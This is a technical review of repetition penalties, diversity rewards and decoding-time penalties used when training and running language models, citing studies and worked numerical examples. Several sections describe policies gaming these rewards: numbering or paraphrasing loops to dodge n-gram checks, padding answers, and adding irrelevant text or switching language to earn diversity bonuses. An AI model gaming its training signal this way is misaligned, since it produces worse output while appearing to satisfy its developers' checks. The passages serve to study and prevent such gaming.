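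*Gazal-R1* (Adly, Samy and Fawzy, 2025), the report on a medical model built from Qwen3 32B, describes a penalty based on distinct-3, counted in words. The penalty applies only when repetition passes a threshold. The cat text has a rep-3 of 0.57, so it would incur the penalty at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.6.

In *ReasonXL*, Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026) trained small models to reason in German, French, Italian and Spanish, using a penalty that combines three checks. The first detects runs of one to five tokens that repeat immediately. The second, for token flooding, applies a quadratically growing penalty to any token that makes up more than 15% of the response. The third detects four or more identical characters in a row. The researchers divide the total by the square root of the response's length, cap it at 1 and give it a weight of 0.3, compared with 1.0 for a correct answer.

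These rules disagree about the same text. The next table applies them to five invented examples, in which nothing repeats apart from the passage described. The first column of results uses N = 40 and −0.05 per token, without a discount:

| Text | Repeated 40-grams | Share of tokens in repeated trigrams | Rep-3 | Short loops and flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The cat sat" three times | 0 | 0.67 | 0.57 | Both detected |
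| 1,000 tokens, ending in 20 extra copies of a 20-token sentence | −20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Not detected |
| The same loop in a 10,000-token response | −20 | 0.04 | 0.04 | Not detected |
| The 1,000-token text, but each copy of the sentence starts with a new number | 0 | 0.38 | 0.34 | Not detected |
| A sound 1,000-token derivation that writes one 10-token formula 20 times | 0 | 0.19 | 0.15 | Not detected |

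In the last column, a sentence repeated 20 times in a row passes because the check for short loops covers only phrases of up to five tokens, and no single token in the sentence is common enough to count as flooding. Other loops of whole sentences, like the line about the maximum and minimum values of f(x) that Zhang and colleagues printed, would probably pass too.

The third row shows the effect of dividing by length. A 400-token loop wastes as much of the reader's time in a long response as in a short one, but a penalty based on shares falls by 90% when the response is ten times longer. Because the ReasonXL penalty uses a square root, it falls by only about 68% for a loop that it detects, while Yeo and colleagues' total penalty doesn't fall at all.

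A penalty based on the share of repeated tokens can create a new incentive to pad responses. If 400 tokens of a 1,000-token response are repeated, the policy can halve its penalty by adding 1,000 useless tokens that aren't repeated.

### Evidence that the penalty prevents collapse

The most dramatic result comes from AdaThink-Med, the medical question-answering method whose Llama runs filled up with loops. Rui, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Inference-Time Compute for Medical Reasoning via Uncertainty Quantification*, first trained each model with ordinary GRPO for 300 steps. They then trained it for another 200 steps with a length reward that favours short correct answers to easy questions and long wrong answers to hard ones. For a wrong answer of L tokens to a hard question, the length reward is

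min( 1, ρ · L / L_hard − 1 )

where L_hard is a running average of the length of answers to hard questions, and ρ is a factor between 0.5 and 1 that falls as the model's uncertainty rises. With ρ = 1, a wrong answer of average length earns 0 and one twice as long earns 1, which then gets a weight of 0.5. Because the average rises as the policy writes more, the policy has to keep lengthening its wrong answers to earn the same reward.

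These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over six medical tests:

| Training | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, 300 steps | 56.72% | 410 |
| Ordinary GRPO, 500 steps | 56.73% | 408 |
| Length reward, no n-gram penalty | 13.26% | 1,024 |
| Length reward with n-gram penalty | 55.59% | 64 |

The average of 1,024 tokens in the third row equals the length limit. The second row suggests that the extra 200 steps didn't cause the collapse by themselves. Adding a length reward to this model produced loops, and adding the penalty Yeo and colleagues designed removed them.

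Qwen2.5-7B went through the same training without the penalty and reached 54.99% with 106 tokens. Rui and colleagues don't know why the models differ. It is hard to recommend the penalty as a routine precaution, because the same reward harmed only one of the two models.

Yeo and colleagues compared runs using the cosine reward with and without the penalty. The run with the penalty scored higher on the tests and produced shorter chains of thought. They present this comparison only as charts, but together with the medical runs it is good evidence that an n-gram penalty can limit the harm when a reward encourages length.

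The other two teams used the penalty without testing its effect. Adly and colleagues adopted both the cosine reward and the penalty after a harsher rule against long answers had cut the average length from 1,428 tokens to 245. Around step 526, their model began to add meaningless phrases and put double asterisks around almost every word, then recovered with further training. The repetition penalty reacted strongly during this period, which suggests that the policy had become unstable and wasn't evading the penalty. The asterisks could in principle defeat a penalty that splits text at spaces, since "cat" and "\*\*cat\*\*" would count as different words.

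Gurgurov and colleagues' SmolLM3-3B model averaged 63.7% on German tests after reinforcement learning, up from 55.8% before it. The original model, reasoning in English, averaged 63.5%. The penalty evidently didn't prevent a recovery, but showing that it helped would require a run without it.

### Evidence that it can lower accuracy

Huang and colleagues were trying to make a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, write shorter solutions. Their method records the length of the shortest correct answer so far to each problem and rewards new correct answers for being shorter still. They then added the trigram penalty as an experiment:

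| Test | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Length without | Length with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.08% | 73.57% | 661 | 404 |
| MATH500 | 81.05% | 73.05% | 2,978 | 2,782 |
| AIME 2024 | 26.56% | 17.71% | 8,171 | 6,996 |

Accuracy fell by 5.5, 8.0 and 8.9 points. Shorter answers can't fully explain the drops, because on MATH500 the model lost eight points with answers only 7% shorter.

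Huang and colleagues suspect that the penalty was too strong, and the formula supports this. Without the penalty, any correct answer scores higher than any wrong one, because a correct answer earns at least 0.3, even if it is far longer than the record, and a wrong answer earns at most 0. With the penalty, a long correct answer with half its tokens in repeated trigrams drops to −0.2, while a short wrong answer with a tenth of its tokens in repeats gets −0.1, so the training favours the wrong answer. How often this happened depends on how repetitive the correct solutions were, which the results don't include. Mathematical writing repeats many short sequences of symbols, so such cases were probably not rare.

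They propose longer n-grams and a smaller weight. Longer n-grams should help because the penalty would no longer count most repeated notation. A smaller weight may help less than expected. The model generated only two responses per problem during training, so if GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the size of the gap between their rewards cancels out, and a smaller weight matters only where it changes which response gets the higher reward. When both responses are correct and similar in length, even a tiny penalty can decide that.

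When Huang and colleagues reduced the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.1, average accuracy fell from 62.2% to 59.6% and then to 59.0%. Removing the length reward entirely raised it to 66.0%. They suspect that GRPO's normalisation offset the smaller weights.

Differences in the rest of the reward may partly explain why the penalty helped in some studies and not in others. In the runs where it helped, another term rewarded long wrong answers. In Huang and colleagues' runs, the length reward already favoured short answers, so the policy had no incentive to pad, and the penalty mostly discouraged ordinary mathematical writing. But the studies also differ in model, algorithm, n-gram size and penalty weight, and none of them changed only one of these at a time.

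### Legitimate repetition

An n-gram penalty applies to repetition whether or not it is useful. With N = 3, it penalizes the normal repetition in code, tables and derivations, a refrain in a poem, and a name that has to appear in full every time in a legal summary. A policy could avoid the penalty by renaming variables or dropping steps, which would make the code or derivation worse.

With N = 40, most of these are not penalized, but longer copies receive large penalties. If a solution restates a 40-token problem exactly before checking its answer, the penalty at 0.05 per token is 2.0 without a discount, which is the most that a correct answer can earn under the cosine reward. The penalty could be larger for a program with two nearly identical functions, or for an answer that quotes a contract clause once in full and again when explaining it.

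These examples follow from the formula. The experiments measured accuracy on mathematics, medicine, general knowledge and reading comprehension, so they don't show how much the penalty harmed code or quotation. The accuracy loss in Huang and colleagues' runs is only indirect evidence, because they did not examine which repeated passages had disappeared. Sorting the penalised tokens in correct answers into notation, restatement and padding, and tracking each category during training, would show which ones shrink.

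An n-gram penalty also affects how a model checks its work. Redoing a calculation often repeats the same lines, so the penalty lowers the reward for it, even when a matching result gives more confidence in the answer. The policy may learn to check by a different method, which would be an improvement, or to stop checking. The fall in accuracy on AIME, where solutions are longest, would be consistent with less checking, but it could also have other causes.

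### Ways around the penalty

Exact matching makes the penalty quick to compute but easy to evade. In the table's fourth example, the policy writes "Attempt 1", "Attempt 2" and so on before each copy of a sentence, so it never repeats a 40-gram, although the reader learns nothing new. Changing one word in every 40 has the same effect. A trigram penalty still applies to most of such a loop, which is the main argument for a small n.

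Sufficiently thorough paraphrasing evades an n-gram penalty for any n. Duan and colleagues found that reasoning models tend to rephrase the same point several times before they begin to copy it, so a policy already paraphrases and only needs to keep doing so instead of moving on to verbatim loops. The larger models that kept correcting themselves after researchers edited out their exact loops did much the same, though no reward had trained them to. The Sudoku generator that learned to avoid repeated digits while getting the grid wrong shows that reinforcement learning can exploit a preference against repetition. These cases make evasion plausible, but none shows a language model switching from copying to paraphrasing when trained against an n-gram penalty.

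A developer could test for this by tracking rep-n and the similarity in meaning between successive passages during training. If rep-n falls while the similarity stays high, the policy has changed only the wording. Yeo and colleagues found that the penalty improved test scores, which suggests that their policy changed more than the wording, at least on average.

Recurring phrases escape as well, since the program empties its set of n-grams before reading the next response.

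### Choosing n, the weight and the threshold

The weight should be large enough that the penalty outweighs any reward a policy gains by padding, but small enough that a correct answer with some repetition still scores higher than a wrong one.

For the cosine reward, the floor is 5π / 14,336, or about 0.0011, which is the most that one more token can add to the reward for a wrong answer. That maximum occurs at half the maximum length. The penalty of 0.05 is about 46 times larger. Without a discount, a penalty of 0.002 would still make each copied token a net loss, but one exact restatement of a 40-token problem would be penalized by 0.08 instead of 2.0. Nobody has reported trying so small a value with this reward. A penalty this small would also need a discount factor very close to 1, because at 0.99 the discounted penalties counted against any one token could never add up to more than 0.2.

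ReasonXL caps its repetition penalty at 0.3, so the penalty can't cancel the 1.0 that a correct answer earns. Huang and colleagues' weight of 1.0 doesn't rule this out. However, once the penalty reaches a cap, the policy can extend the loop without losing any more reward.

A small n suits conversation, where even short phrases shouldn't recur very often, and a large n suits mathematics and code. Yeo and colleagues did not vary N, and the studies with N = 3 used a different formula, so there is no direct evidence of which value is best. A sensible test is to apply the proposed penalty to correct answers that the model wrote before reinforcement learning. If the penalty noticeably lowers their reward, n is too small or the weight is too large.

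Gurgurov and colleagues did something similar when they filtered their training data, which consisted of millions of reasoning examples they had translated from English. They wanted to remove faulty translations, including ones that contained loops. They also ran all the checks on the English originals, and 97.2% passed, compared with about 77% of the translations. If the originals were sound, the checks reject about 3% of good text. Their limits for loops were far looser than a penalty that starts at the second copy. To count as a loop, a text needed at least 30 identical tokens in a row, at least 15 copies of a phrase of two to five tokens, or a compression ratio of 18 or more in a text of at least 200 tokens.

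A threshold allows for a normal amount of repetition, but it also lets a policy add copies without penalty until it reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 0.3 on rep-3, a policy that otherwise writes very varied prose could fill almost a third of its response with copies. A single extra copy that crosses the threshold may also trigger a large penalty. Subtracting only the excess above the threshold avoids this jump. Another option is to penalise copies only from the third onward, which would protect a quotation or a restated problem and still penalise most of a long loop.

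### Stopping a loop during training

A training program can stop a response when it detects a loop, instead of letting the loop run and penalising it afterwards. If the loop starts at token 2,000 and the limit is 14,336, this avoids generating about 12,000 tokens. It also prevents the model from earning a length reward by repeating itself, provided that the stopped response gets a low score.

The score matters because some training programs ignore unfinished responses. Adly and colleagues excluded responses that reached the length limit from the update, to keep incomplete text from adding noise. The repetition term therefore directly penalizes only loops that end by themselves, not those that run to the limit. A program that stops loops early and then excludes them would also leave them without a direct penalty. Counting the stopped response as a failure penalizes the loop, but under GRPO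 it also lowers the probability of every other token in the response, including the sound reasoning before the loop.

A method from work on factual errors suggests how to assign the blame more precisely. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, trained small models to answer questions about a passage. When a checker finds a reasoning step that the passage doesn't support, their program cuts the response there and has the model write a new continuation from the sound part. Let R be the reward for the original response and R′ the reward for the new one. The shared beginning effectively receives the average of the two, and the endings receive the difference:

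- the original ending gets −(R′ − R) / 2
- the new ending gets +(R′ − R) / 2

If a looping response earned 0 and its replacement earned 1, the reasoning they share would get the average, 0.5. Relative to that average, the loop would get −0.5 and the new ending +0.5. The comparison penalises the loop without a formula for repetition and gives the policy an example of what to write instead. To keep the compute the same, Nie and colleagues start with half the usual number of responses and use the other half for new continuations.

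They tested this on unsupported claims, not on loops. A model that loops because it is stuck may fail again from the same point, as the small model nearly always did in tests by Pipis and colleagues. If most replacements fail too, R and R′ are equal and the policy learns nothing from the comparison. Cutting further back or using a stronger model's continuation might help.

Stopping generation also requires a more reliable detector than a penalty does, because a false alarm turns a correct solution into a failure instead of just lowering the reward by a fraction of a point. The stopping rule should therefore trigger only after many consecutive copies, ideally of phrases much longer than five tokens, and should treat tables and code separately.

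## Rewarding responses for differing from one another

An n-gram penalty can't reduce the use of a phrase that appears once in most responses. To do that, the reward has to depend on what other responses contain. A diversity reward measures how much each response differs from the others in the group that GRPO samples for the same prompt, and combines the result with the reward model's score.

### Four answers, three with the same opening

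The usual measure for response i is its average distance from the rest of the group:

D(i) = average of d(i, j) over the other responses j

The training reward is then either a sum, r(i) + w · D(i), where w is a weight, or a product, r(i) × D(i).

Suppose four answers about keeping bread fresh are equally useful and would each score 1.0. Three of them open with "Picture a lighthouse", and the reward model adds 0.4 for that. Let the distance between two answers be 0 if they share an opening and 1 if they don't. The advantages below are differences from the group's mean:

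| | Each of the three | The fourth |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model score | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| Advantage from the score alone | +0.10 | −0.30 |
| Average distance from the others | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Advantage from the sum, with w = 1 | −0.07 | +0.20 |
| Advantage from the product | −0.13 | +0.40 |

On the score alone, training makes the lighthouse more common. With either diversity term, it makes the lighthouse rarer.

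The sum works only if w is above 0.6, and a developer who doesn't know the size of the bonus has to guess w. The product has no weight to set, but it depends on the zero point of the reward model's scale, which is arbitrary. If every score were 3 points lower, the three lighthouse answers would get −1.6 × 0.33 = −0.53 and the fourth would get −2.0, so the lighthouse answers would again get the higher reward. *Creative Priming* (2026) describes a version that avoids this by first passing the score through a logistic function, which keeps the quality term positive.

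Unlike Dynalize's fixed deduction, this pressure grows with the phrase's frequency. If a share p of the answers have the phrase and each of the others opens differently, the expected product is 1.4 × (1 − p) with the phrase and 1.0 without it. These products are equal at p = 0.29, so the phrase should settle at a moderate frequency instead of spreading to every answer or disappearing. But if all four answers in a group already share the opening, every product is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

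The example also assumes that the distance depends only on the opening. Real measures compare whole answers, so three words out of 200 barely affect them. If the distance were 0.30 between answers that share the opening and 0.32 otherwise, the products would be 0.43 with the lighthouse and 0.32 without, and training would still favour the lighthouse.

### Comparing each turn with the one before

The first diversity rewards for neural chatbots compared successive turns in a conversation. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, because earlier models soon got stuck exchanging lines such as "See you later". One part of their reward was

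−log cos( h(i), h(i+1) )

where h(i) and h(i+1) are vectors representing two successive turns by the same speaker. A cosine similarity of 0.95 earns 0.05, a similarity of 0.5 earns 0.69, and a similarity of 0.1 earns 2.30. Two other terms rewarded coherence with the preceding turns and lines that were unlikely to draw a dull reply.

Simulated conversations lasted an average of 4.48 turns before a dull or repeated line, up from 3.40 for the initial model. Judges preferred the trained model's five-turn conversations 72% of the time and the initial model's 12% of the time. For single replies, the two were nearly even, at 40% to 36%. The researchers did not test the similarity term separately, so its share of the gain is unknown.

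The policy also learned to get round this reward by repeating a cycle of several turns. In one conversation, the speakers go through "How old are you?", "Twelve. What's your name?" and "Daniel", then start again with the roles swapped. Each speaker says three different things before repeating one, so no two successive turns match. Li, Monroe and colleagues also found that the policy started less relevant topics, and described a trade-off between relevance and avoiding repetition.

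Tan, Ouchi and Sakti (2026), in *SimPOTrans*, use a more limited penalty for translating speech while the speaker is still talking. During training, the policy hears two more seconds of audio at a time and writes the next segment of the translation. Its most frequent error was to repeat content from the previous segment. For segment m, the overlap is

o(m) = distinct n-grams in segment m that also occur in segment m − 1 / all distinct n-grams in segment m

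and the penalty is the average of max(0, o(m) − 0.65) over all adjacent pairs, multiplied by 0.05. If 16 of a segment's 20 distinct n-grams also occur in the previous one, the overlap is 0.8 and the excess is 0.15. The threshold leaves room for a speaker who really does repeat a term.

Even if every segment copied the one before it, the penalty would deduct only 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.0175, on a scale where translation quality runs from 0 to 1. It can still matter because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. In Tan and colleagues' charts, the penalty improved the balance between quality and delay more consistently than a second added term, which rewarded following the speaker's word order. Two alternating segments would escape this penalty, much as the "Daniel" cycle escaped the older one.

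*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) tested a diversity reward in conversations between several models. The reward compares each response with the recent history, an early point in the conversation, and what the other models are currently writing. Measured diversity rose both within and between conversations.

### Choosing rarer examples for preference training

Diversity can also enter through the choice of training pairs. DPO normally trains on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, changed the selection and left the DPO formula alone. Their method, DivPO, works as follows:

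1. It samples a pool of responses to one prompt and scores them with a reward model.
2. It puts the responses near the top of the score range in one set and those near the bottom in another. A setting ρ fixes how wide these bands are. If scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%, the sets contain scores above 7 and below 3.
3. It takes the rarest response from the top set as the preferred example and the most typical response from the bottom set as the rejected one.

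Rarity can mean a low probability under the policy, infrequent words, or the verdict of a language-model judge.

In one test, the policy had to invent a person with a first name, a birthplace and a job. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B chose the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. Each model generated 10,000 people. The share of distinct values among the valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes, was 24% before training, 9% after ordinary DPO on fresh samples and 54% after DivPO with the word-frequency criterion. Nearly all of DivPO's outputs were in the required format. The test is unusually favourable to DivPO because every output answers the same prompt, so it measures only variety within a prompt.

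In a second test, models listed five words for a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's but scored 6.4% lower on the reward model. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 11 of DPO's 16 lists included "witness" and 10 included "global". DivPO's most common word, "omniscient", appeared in 5 lists. DivPO and DPO had the same average score for this title.

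*Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) keeps the preference pairs but adds each sample's deviation to the training objectives of DPO and a related method, ORPO, so that the policy learns more from good but unusual writing. Deviation is how much a sample differs from the others for the same prompt. It is calculated from cosine distances between text embeddings, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*.

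Selecting for diversity can also favour short texts by accident, so *Diverse, not Short* matches the lengths of the two responses in each training pair. Training on only 3,000 pairs made its models' responses more diverse in wording and meaning on creative tasks.

### Grouping responses by meaning

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DARLING, a method that uses the comparison in reinforcement learning. A trained classifier decides whether two responses say essentially the same thing. A response's diversity is the share of the other responses that differ from it, and its reward is its diversity multiplied by its quality. If two of four jokes about programming rely on the double meaning of "bug" and the other two differ from those and from each other, the "bug" jokes each get a diversity of 2/3 and the other two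 each get 1.

DARLING also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-4o judging the two win rates. All three rows below ordinary GRPO omit the division:

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Creative-writing win rate | Different answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
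| GRPO without the division | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality × share of unique 4-grams | 53.8% | 71.9% | 3.59 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

Li, Zhang and colleagues stress that DARLING beats ordinary GRPO on quality as well as diversity. The third row suggests that more than half of the AlpacaEval gain and nearly all of the creative-writing gain came from dropping the division. The diversity gain came from the diversity term, but it also depended on dropping the division, because DARLING reached only 3.35 different answers when it kept the division.

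In mathematics, where an answer checker supplied the quality score, a Qwen3-4B model averaged 26.9% accuracy on four competition tests when trained with DARLING and 23.4% when trained with GRPO. The chance that at least one of 128 attempts was correct was 61.0% with DARLING and 53.4% with GRPO. A policy that uses several methods evidently finds solutions that a narrower one misses.

### Two clusters instead of many answers

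An average distance can be high even when half the answers are duplicates. Suppose two of four answers share one embedding and the other two share an embedding pointing in the opposite direction. If distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, each answer is at distance 0 from its duplicate and 2 from the other two, an average of 1.33. Four embeddings spread evenly, like lines from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners, also average 1.33.

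Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found this in practice in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*. They trained a policy to recommend a city to visit and sampled it 100 times. It kept recommending the same city when trained with the reward model alone, and mostly recommended two cities when average distance was added.

Their alternative, DQO, scores the group as a whole. It puts the similarities between all pairs of responses into a matrix L, whose determinant is the squared volume that the embeddings span. Near-copies flatten that volume towards zero, so the researchers add the identity matrix I to keep the logarithm finite. The diversity term for response i is

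α · log[ det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I) ]

where L₋ᵢ is the matrix without that response and α is a weight. For the two pairs of duplicates, det(L + I) is 5, while for the evenly spread vectors it is 12.7. If the three lighthouse answers had identical embeddings and the fourth was unrelated, the term would be 0.29 for each of the three and 0.69 for the fourth with α = 1. The difference of 0.4 would just about cancel the bonus. The policy trained this way recommended the widest range of cities.

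*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) solves the same problem with a simpler rule. Its method, MoDA, scores each response by its distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, so a response with an exact copy gets zero. MoDA also gives each of the six responses in a group a different instruction, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6", and the policy learns to answer differently in each role. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades and the original Qwen3-8B gave 18.

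### How policies exploit each measure

A policy can raise a reward for unusual wording by adding any text that the other responses lack. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' mathematics runs with the 4-gram reward, the policy switched language or added reflections after its answer. In one example, it solved a geometry problem, gave the answer 8, and then wrote about what it had learned and how hard the problem was. Average accuracy was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for GRPO without a diversity reward. Self-BLEU also compares wording, so a reward based on it would probably lead to the same padding.

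Measures of difference in meaning are harder to raise with odd words, but a policy can raise them by going off topic. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues first combined their embedding-based diversity term with a reward for correct final answers. The policy earned that reward by answering correctly, then added random or irrelevant content. The researchers had to replace the answer check with a reward model that scores the whole response.

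The bonus's effect also depends on which responses can earn it. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), rewarding diversity in all answers, or only in wrong ones, made responses extremely long and severely lowered test performance. A length penalty stopped most of the growth, but performance stayed poor. Rewarding diversity only among correct answers largely avoided the problem. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) applies the same restriction when training a model to rewrite text, and rewards each valid version for the diversity it adds to the set.

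When no program can check the answer, MoDA rewards a response for being different only if it meets a quality threshold. To set the threshold for each prompt, MoDA scores five responses from the original model and picks a value slightly above the lowest score. This threshold is modest, so a separate quality reward still favours better answers, and penalties apply to excess length, the wrong language and formatting faults.

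With only the diversity reward, the policy was the most diverse of the variants, but its accuracy in the numbered roles collapsed. Replacing the gate with a sum gave little diversity at a weight of 1 and lowered accuracy in the roles at weights of 10 and 100. Li, Zhang and colleagues found less difference between the two ways of combining rewards. After they put quality and diversity on the same scale, adding them gave 5.23 different answers per prompt and multiplying them gave 5.49.

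### What the extra variety costs

A diversity reward penalises a repeated correct answer just as it penalises a repeated catchphrase. Suppose the prompt in the four-response example had asked for Albert Einstein's birthday, and three answers had given the right date and the fourth a wrong one. If the reward model scored the right date only 0.4 higher, the numbers in the table would be the same, and training would favour the wrong date. Multiplying the diversity reward by an answer checker's score prevents this, because a wrong answer then scores zero however unusual it is.

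This may explain why DARLING raised accuracy in its original mathematics runs but lowered it when the MoDA researchers retrained it on general prompts with a reward model. In their version, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 63.5% on the mathematics test GSM8K and from 82% to 63% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, rose from 22% to 52%. Researchers don't always tune a rival method as carefully as their own. A second version, trained on the type of data DARLING originally used, fell only to 77.9% on GSM8K.

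MoDA handles the birthday problem by letting users leave out the role number, which returns the model to its standard behaviour. In that mode, its average accuracy was 73.2%, up from 62.9% before training, although the version that reasons before answering fell from 90.3% to 83.9% on GSM8K. When that version used numbered roles, its embedding diversity tripled, but its quality score on NoveltyBench, a set of prompts with many good answers, fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

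Other methods have a smaller trade-off. On general instructions, DQO with α = 1 raised the share of distinct 4-grams from 0.64 to 0.69 and the reward-model score from 5.65 to 5.92. With α = 2, the share reached 0.82 but the score fell to 5.42. DARLING's win rate on hard prompts was 31.1%, compared with 33.9% for ordinary GRPO, though the error ranges overlap.

Rewarding differences also takes more computation. Comparing every pair in a group of 8 responses takes 28 comparisons, so DARLING's batches of 32 prompts require up to 896 per training step. Embeddings require less computation, because the program processes each response once and then only multiplies vectors. Larger groups give the policy more responses to differ from, but it has to generate the extra text. For the story keywords, Lanchantin and colleagues generated 100 responses to each of 5,000 prompts, or half a million lists, to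 choose one pair per prompt.

### The same phrase under different prompts

All the group-based methods compare responses to one prompt, so they can fail to discourage a phrase that recurs across prompts. Suppose a policy with six roles always starts with "Picture a lighthouse" in role 1, "Imagine a river" in role 2, and so on. Every group contains six different openings, even though each role repeats its own opening whatever the subject.

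Something similar happened to the GLM-4-9B model trained in the MoDA paper. The reward model tended to favour long answers, and the policy learned to add preambles such as "As a model...". Deleting these preambles from its NoveltyBench answers raised the quality score from 2.74 to 3.30. The diversity reward had not prevented the stock openings, probably because the text after them still differed between answers.

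Answers in the same group can repeat a phrase if the diversity measure ignores it. Li, Zhang and colleagues print four answers from a DARLING-trained model that was asked to pick a number from 1 to 100. The answers give three different numbers, whereas the original model chose 53 every time. But three of the four say that the number came from a "cryptographically strong pseudorandom number generator". Asked for a random animal, the same model names an axolotl, a narwhal and two quokkas, and three of the four answers use the phrase "more interesting than". A classifier trained to judge whether answers differ in substance would probably not count either phrase as repetition.

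Diversity rewards can similarly miss repetition in story structure. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that the types of opening and emotional arcs in stories became less varied even under training methods designed to preserve diversity. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) rewards differences in genre, style, tone and named entities, including the main characters. That should discourage giving every hero the same name, but stories could still share a stock first sentence.

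One remedy is to compare responses with something outside the group. *RebuttalAgent* (2026), which trains a model to answer peer reviewers, gives a bonus to replies whose meaning differs from a fixed set of generic ones. The set is the same for every prompt, so a reply that follows one of these templates loses the bonus even if nothing else in its group resembles it. In the published comparison, the model trained without the bonus wrote repetitive, templated replies. But a fixed set can't include phrases the policy picks up later in training, so someone would have to keep adding them.

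To discourage recurring phrases, a reward would need to count how many prompts in a batch get answers containing the same phrase, and deduct only for use beyond the rate in human writing. Comparing embeddings across the whole batch wouldn't help much, because a shared phrase barely affects how similar the embeddings are when the answers cover different subjects.

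## Penalties during generation, and training against overused phrases

Changing the reward requires training the model, but anyone running a finished model can alter its token probabilities as it generates text. In most software this takes one setting and very little computation, so it is a common first response to loops.

### The standard formulas

At each step, a language model gives every token a raw score called a logit, z, and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function:

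P(i) = e^(z(i)) / Σ e^(z(j)), summed over all tokens j in the vocabulary

A generation-time penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared, before this conversion.

*CTRL* (2019), which describes a language model of the same name, introduced what most software now calls the repetition penalty. In its example, a good model asked for the capital of Australia gives Canberra the highest probability but leaves some for Sydney and Melbourne, so random sampling sometimes produces a wrong answer. Greedy decoding picks Canberra but tends to produce loops in longer text. As a compromise, the paper proposed decoding greedily while dividing the logit of every token already generated by a factor θ of about 1.2.

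Dividing a negative logit moves it towards zero, which makes the token more likely instead of less. A user pointed this out in 2019 to Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library for running models. The corrected rule for a token that has already appeared is

z′ = z / θ if z is positive or zero, and z′ = z · θ if z is negative

The presence and frequency penalties subtract instead. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for developers, gives the formula for both:

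z′ = z − c · α_frequency − (1 if c > 0, otherwise 0) · α_presence

where c is the number of times the model has already sampled the token. The guide suggests values of 0.1 to 1 for mild suppression and warns that values up to 2 can noticeably lower quality.

Suppose a token in a loop has a probability of 0.99, and the other candidates have not appeared yet. A presence penalty of 1 lowers that probability only to 0.97, so the loop continues. A frequency penalty of 0.3 grows with each copy, and after twenty copies it lowers the probability from 0.99 to about 0.20. But the frequency penalty also applies to common words. In a long answer that has used "the" 200 times, it lowers the logit of "the" by 60, so the model effectively can't use the word again.

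N-gram blocking is stricter. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) set a token's probability to zero whenever it would complete a trigram that the summary already contained. This suited the task because the human-written summaries almost never repeated a trigram. In one of the two news collections, the summaries averaged only 53 tokens.

Longer texts often need to repeat trigrams. If each word is one token, a biography that has mentioned "Mary Ann Evans" can contain "Mary Ann" again, but not followed by "Evans". A surname of four tokens can appear only once. In Python, a program that contains the line "for i in range(n):" can't contain it again, because "in" has zero probability after the second "for i". Renaming the variable to j avoids this, but the opening bracket after "in range" then completes another repeated trigram. The model has to write something else there,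 so the code probably won't run.

The same paper shows that blocking repeated phrases does little to correct a bad reward. One of its models was trained only to maximise ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with human summaries. It had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores of the models compared on that collection, but human judges gave it 4.18 out of 10 for readability, against 6.76 for a model trained only to imitate human summaries. Its summaries tended to end in fragments such as "In. . . And." even though the decoder blocked repeated trigrams. A model trained on both objectives scored 7.04 for readability.

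### A penalty that depends on an arbitrary offset

*Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (Hollows, July 2026) documents a further fault in the corrected repetition penalty. The penalty treats positive and negative logits differently, so its strength depends on where zero falls among them. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same number to every logit therefore leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so training does not directly determine where zero falls.

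With θ = 1.2, the penalty lowers a logit of −1 by 0.2, to −1.2. Adding 4 to every logit doesn't change the model's probabilities before the penalty, but the penalty now lowers the same token's logit by 0.5, from 3 to 2.5.

To measure the effect, Hollows ran each of five models twice, once with 5 added to every logit and once with 5 subtracted. In each run, the model continued 200 Wikipedia passages by 200 tokens with greedy decoding. Without a penalty, the two runs were identical. With θ = 1.3, between 58% and 96% of tokens differed across the models. Most of these differences followed from earlier ones, since one changed word affects the text after it, but on four of the models the median first difference came within the first ten tokens. A presence penalty of 1 produced no differences.

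Models differ widely in where zero falls among their logits. Among tokens that had already appeared, 17% had positive logits in GPT-2 and 95% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A value of θ that works well for one model is therefore a poor guide to the right value for another.

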